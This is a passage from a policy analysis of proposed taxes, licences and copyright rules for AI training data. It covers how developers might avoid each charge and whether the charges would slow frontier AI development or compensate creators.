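*Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes an income tax on each AI program, with a rate that depends on how the program scores on various harms. One score would measure how much of its training data is under copyright. The law would treat each program as a legal person in its own company, to keep the tax separate from the owner's other business. An owner that refused to set up the company would be fully liable for any damage. Avi-Yonah argues that a tax is more flexible than a ban and faster than the courts, noting that the lawsuit over Google's book scanning took ten years. But if the score measured the share of copyrighted text, a developer could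 halve it by doubling the dataset with public-domain text, without removing any copyrighted text or paying its owners.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would leave training untaxed and tax the tokens that models process for customers. They describe a surcharge on sales to final consumers, 10% in their example, with business customers exempt. They want to replace tax revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers, without discouraging AI development. They rate the risk to innovation as high for a tax on FLOP and low for a tax on tokens sold. Sammet and Wale's tax is close to a FLOP tax, and they proposed it because it might slow innovation.

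| Charge | Who pays | What it depends on | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sammet and Wale's tax | Developer | Parameters times bytes of data | Every training run |
| US copyright, if fair use fails | Developer that copied without permission | Number of works | Once for past copying, then by agreement |
| EU opt-outs | Developer that wants reserved works | Negotiation | By agreement |
| UK copyright | Commercial developer training in the UK | Negotiation | By agreement |
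| India's proposed licence | Company selling the model | Worldwide revenue | Every year |
| Tax on presumed use of the commons | Company earning from the model | Profit, less a credit for licensed data | Every year |
| Avi-Yonah's tax | The AI program, as a separate company | Income and harm scores | Every year |
| Irwin and colleagues' tax | AI provider | Sales to final consumers | Every sale |

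None of these measures is the simple charge per training token that the scaling-law calculations assumed. Most work more like a flat fee, so they give a developer little reason to build a larger model than it otherwise would just to train on less text.

### How developers could avoid paying

Developers could most easily avoid Sammet and Wale's tax by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as they are already doing. A developer whose trillion-parameter model practised on 140,000 tasks of 1,000 tokens each would owe about $71,000, even if the practice took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting the model's own attempts as data, or by taxing FLOP directly. Copyright has the same gap, since a developer can use extra compute and practice in place of works it can't get. A charge on revenue gives developers no reason to make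 that substitution, because they owe the same amount whatever they trained on.

Synthetic data is a less certain way to avoid these charges. Under Sammet and Wale's formula, a generated byte costs as much as a human one. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so a model that has learned those facts lawfully can restate them in new words. Rewriting a protected page directly is riskier, because the developer has to copy the page first. ROSS trained on memos built from Westlaw's headnotes rather than on a plain copy of them, and a court still ruled against it. The tax on presumed use of the commons would cover synthetic text by counting the history of the model that wrote it, and of the data behind that model, as part of the text's own history. That history would be hard to audit after several generations of models.

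Distillation would let a follower benefit from data that another company had paid for. If a developer trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of answers from the trillion-parameter model, it would owe $15 million under Sammet and Wale's tax, a thousandth of what the larger model's developer owed. The leader would bear nearly all the cost and could lose its advantage within months. Distillation might slow the frontier more than the tax itself, by making it less profitable to be first, but it would also spread the most capable models' abilities more widely. The follower would owe a charge on revenue as soon as it sold its model, but not if it gave the model away.

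Developers can often avoid a charge on the act of training by moving abroad, but moving does little to avoid a charge on sales. Copyright is mostly territorial, and Japan and Singapore allow a good deal of copying for training. In the British case of Getty Images v. Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training. OpenAI relied on that case in India, where the news agency ANI is suing it. The Delhi High Court rejected the argument that foreign servers put the case outside its jurisdiction, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). It reasoned that OpenAI had accessed the articles from India and served the answers to users there, and that storage in the US was only the last step. The court denied ANI interim relief in July 2026, so OpenAI doesn't yet have to pay or stop.

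European lawmakers took a similar approach to foreign training. The AI Act's preamble says that any company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect European opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. Avi-Yonah and Irwin and colleagues would also tax AI where its users are. Servers and programmers can move, but a developer can escape a tax on sales to Indians or Europeans only by giving up those customers. A company might leave a small country to avoid the tax, but the EU, India and the US are probably large enough that leaving would cost more than paying.

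Some companies already hold large stocks of private data, and a price on public text would make that data more valuable. Meta has its users' posts, Google has YouTube and OpenAI has its customers' conversations. The companies' terms of service usually give them permission to use this material, so copyright charges wouldn't apply to most of it. Under the tax on presumed use of the commons, they might also lower their bills by claiming it as properly acquired data, although the users who created it weren't paid. A law meant to reward the public could therefore give an advantage to the companies that hold the most user data.

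### Which charges would slow the frontier

A court ruling that requires permission could slow progress much more than a compulsory licence would. Under a compulsory licence, the text stays available and the developer pays for it. If developers need permission, owners can refuse, as Thomson Reuters did, and nobody can negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages. By the earlier calculation, limiting a developer to the openly licensed text in the Common Pile would delay a run the size of Grok 4 by 20 to 29 months. The real delay would be shorter because large publishers would sell licences and Congress might create a compulsory one. Still, a broad defeat for fair use is the existing legal route most likely to slow US developers noticeably.

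Sammet and Wale's tax could cause a longer delay, but only if all the main countries with AI industries collected it and it covered reinforcement learning. If one country adopted it alone, training would probably move to other countries. A much lower rate would be easier to keep in place but would achieve little. A tax equal to the compute bill would double the cost of a training run and delay it by about five months.

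European opt-outs have barely reduced the supply of text so far, and in experiments, models trained without the opted-out pages performed almost as well outside medicine. Opt-outs could matter more if owners of specialised material used them widely. The Indian licence and Irwin and colleagues' tax would mostly move money from AI companies and their customers to writers or governments. Both could slow progress indirectly by making investment in AI less attractive, but a charge of a few per cent of revenue is small beside budgets that grow several-fold a year.

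Negotiated licences are likely to favour the largest companies. A publisher has little reason to negotiate with a start-up that can pay only a few thousand dollars, and legal uncertainty is expensive for anyone without a large legal budget. ROSS no longer operates, six years after Thomson Reuters sued it, while Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on. Large copyright owners have a similar advantage. Avi-Yonah doubts that any US newspaper other than the New York Times could afford a lawsuit like the one it brought. Charging a share of revenue is much easier on small developers, who pay little until they earn something.

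Taxes on training can also protect developers who trained their models before the tax began. Sammet and Wale concede that governments couldn't tax existing models retroactively, but argue that AI research was already very unequal and that the revenue could help poorer groups catch up. That would depend on how governments spent it. If they spent it on a universal basic income, which Sammet and Wale also suggest, new developers would get no help with the tax.

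### Delay or fair pay

Sammet and Wale hoped that a data tax would win support both from people who want to slow AI and from people who want writers to be paid. The two groups can support the same law for a while, and Sammet and Wale expected artists angry about scraping and workers worried about their jobs to back the tax. But the revenue would go to social programmes or safety research, with no payments to individual creators.

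The two groups would also disagree about how to tell whether a law was working. Avi-Yonah observes that "the ideal regulatory tax raises zero revenue", because people stop doing what it taxes. For someone who wants writers to earn a living from AI, a tax that raised nothing because training had stopped would be a failure. Compulsory licences suit this second group because they produce income only if developers keep training and selling models, and they prevent owners from withholding their work.

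Economists have warned that taxes on AI could reduce growth and investment, and a tax that rises with a model's abilities seems especially open to this criticism. Supporters of the tax on presumed use of the commons answer that it falls only on abilities a company can't account for, so a developer that licensed all its data and could prove that the data mattered would owe almost nothing. They want companies to avoid the tax by buying licences, though someone hoping the tax would delay AI development would see this as a loophole.

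They also answer the complaint that payments would be tiny. In their example, even if the government took the whole $5 billion that it presumed came from the commons, dividing it among everyone in the US would give each person about $15. This is partly why they would rather spend the money on shared projects such as open datasets and public services. Individual authors could still sell licences, and would have more bargaining power if buying one reduced the developer's tax.
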